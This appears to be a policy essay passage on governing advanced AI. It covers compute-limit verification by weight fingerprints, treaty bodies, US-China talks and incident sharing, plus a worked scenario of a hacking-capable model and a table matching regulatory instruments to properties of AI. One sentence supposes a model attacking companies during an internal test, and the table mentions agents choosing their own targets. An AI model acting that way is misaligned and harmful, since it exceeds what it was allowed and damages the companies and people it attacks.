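In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check compliance with a compute limit. Chips would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The developer would give its training records to inspectors, who would rerun small parts of the training and check whether the resulting weights matched the fingerprints. Inspectors could detect a false account without watching the whole run. But the method would require special software or hardware on a large share of the world's advanced chips, and developers would have to trust inspectors with valuable secrets.

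Afina and Lewis would begin with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research but doesn't inspect anyone. They also mention the International Telecommunication Union, whose members revise its radio regulations at conferences usually held every three or four years. That is too slow for technical limits on AI. Treaty members could instead agree on the dangers to prevent and let an agency's technical staff update the tests for them.

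American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can easily verify that the other is keeping this promise, but both have a strong interest in keeping it. An agreement not to develop stronger AI would be much harder to maintain, because each side could gain from breaking it.

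Sharing information about incidents is a more realistic goal. If American AI agents entered a Chinese ministry's network by accident, a quick explanation could stop China from treating the intrusion as an attack. Records that outsiders could check would help China decide whether to believe the explanation. The two governments also share an interest in keeping some capabilities from terrorists, but an agreement would make little difference unless it included open-weight developers.

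### One model under every instrument

Suppose an American company uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than almost any human expert. The company offers the model only as a hosted service. New York requires the company to publish a risk assessment, and the EU requires it to test the model and reduce the dangers. A licensing body could limit access for the first few months to people who maintain browsers, operating systems and hospital equipment.

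If a customer uses the model to rob a bank, the criminal law applies and the provider's records can help the police. If the provider ignored warnings about that customer, the bank may be able to sue it. Compulsory insurance would help pay for a larger loss and give the provider an extra reason to watch its customers. If the model starts attacking companies during a test, the rules would let a regulator stop it only if they cover internal use before release. Other countries can learn about the model from published tests, but they have to trust what the United States tells them about its own secret use of it.

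Suppose that six months later a foreign laboratory publishes the weights of an equally capable model that took only 6 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below all the compute thresholds. The EU could still designate the model because of its capabilities, but copies would already be spreading. American licensing can't stop a foreign laboratory from publishing, and an order to American websites would only make the model somewhat harder to find. The laboratory may have too little money to pay for the damage from a major attack, and the victim may be unable to prove which model the attacker used.

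Hacking is still a crime, but the police no longer have a provider's records. Chip controls might have delayed the laboratory's training, and an agreement with its government might have delayed publication. After publication, the main protection is the repairs defenders made during the six months. A hospital that got early access to the American model and installed the fixes would be much safer, but one without staff to install them would be about as exposed as if nobody had restricted anything.

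### Matching rules to properties

| Property of AI | Instruments that suit it | Why they suit it | What they still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many uses | Rules on uses, enforced by sector regulators, and ordinary liability | They restrict harmful uses and leave the rest alone | Attackers whom nobody can identify, and agents that choose their own targets |
| Copyable | Tests, staged access and secure storage before weights spread; resilience afterwards | Nobody can recall the copies | Open-weight models from countries without such rules, and targets with weak defences |
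| Rare large harm | Compulsory insurance with a shared pool, independent tests and a power to stop dangerous models | They act before a loss that the developer could not pay for | Dangers that tests don't reveal, and losses above the insured amount |
| Unordered action | Containment and monitoring during internal tests, fast incident reports, and liability for the developer or operator | They bind the people who run the agents, before as well as after release | Incidents that the company itself doesn't notice |
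| State rivalry | Chip controls, incident warnings between governments and agreements limited to what inspectors can check | They depend on physical things that governments can count, or on interests that rivals share | Secret copies, small training runs and military use |
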